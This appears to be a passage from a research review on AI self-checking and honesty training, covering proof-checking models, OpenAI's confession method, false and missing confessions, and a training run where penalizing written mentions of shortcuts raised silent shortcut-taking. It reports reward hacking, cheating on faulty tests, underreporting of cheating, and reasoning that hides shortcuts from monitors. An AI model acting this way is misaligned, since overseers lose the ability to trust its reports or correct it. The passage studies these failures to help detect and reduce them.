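As the solver improved, its errors became harder to find. Shao and colleagues responded by checking each new proof many times and having the second checker vote on every reported problem. This replaced human scoring entirely in the last two rounds of training. They argue that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. If so, a checker can list many doubtful faults, as long as a reliable second check removes the false alarms before anyone revises the answer.

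The finished model both wrote and checked proofs. For the hardest problems, it began with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and rewrote the best for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the results and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Repeated approvals from one model aren't independent, but the experts' grades support them on these problems. The results reflect the whole system and a great deal of computation, so we can't tell from them how much the second checker contributed.

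### Confessions

A model can also report faults in how it did a task, such as an instruction it broke. In 2025, OpenAI researchers described a training method for this called confessions. After its main answer, the model writes a second output about where it may have broken its instructions, and the reward for that output depends only on honesty. Willison (2026) quotes the researchers, who compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can report its own misbehavior and still keep the reward it got for it.

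Without this separation, a model could lose its original reward by confessing, so training would discourage confession. Training still requires a grader to judge whether the confession is honest. If the grader can't find a fault, it can't tell whether a denial is true, so the method may work least well for faults that are hard to detect.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that confession training changes the same parameters the model uses for its ordinary work, so it could in theory make the model less capable. The paper's alternative is to train an honest reviewer in added parameters that stay switched off while the model does its main task.

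Confessions can also be false. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B admitted to traits it had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. *Did you lie?* counts all of these confessions as false, but a few may have been accurate, since ordinary models sometimes invent citations.

Models can also fail in the opposite way, by not reporting real misconduct. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) studied 44 model versions on tasks where the instructions conflicted with faulty tests. About 83% of the final reports from agents that hadn't cheated mentioned the conflict, compared with about 51% of those from agents that had. Neither paper tests OpenAI's method, but both show why a confession, or the lack of one, needs checking.

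### Fewer mentions of cheating, but no less cheating

Training can change what a model writes about its behavior without improving the behavior. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run with a penalty for taking shortcuts, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

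Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more evidence from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and wasn't part of training any production model. Solution features that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common during training. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

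If the shortcuts also became 26% more common, from 100 at the start to 126 by the end, the number the model took silently would have risen from about 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the run by the model's written reasoning would have thought the problem had more than halved.

The training methods for objections carry this risk to different degrees. Self-Disagreement compares the ruling and the final answer with a known right answer, so a model can't earn those rewards by sounding more careful. It doesn't check the reasons, though, and a model could reach a correct ruling with a poor argument. Abbasloo and Cheng had three other models rate the arguments in 350 cases where Qwen kept its answer both before and after training. The share with poor reasoning fell from 20.2% to 12.6%, so the reasons seem to have improved here too.

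DeepSeekMath-V2 is more at risk of teaching a checker to leave out faults that its judge wouldn't recognize, because the reward depends on another model's assessment of the written faults. The same could happen if developers simply penalized false alarms. The list of objections would get shorter, but that alone wouldn't show that the checker had become better at telling real faults from invented ones.

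In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) also warn that penalizing detected cheating can teach a model to cheat in ways the detector misses. They instead let the model learn from the detected cases, but confine that learning to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. Deleting those parameters also prevented some cheating the detector had missed, though they have tried this only with small models and simple detectors.
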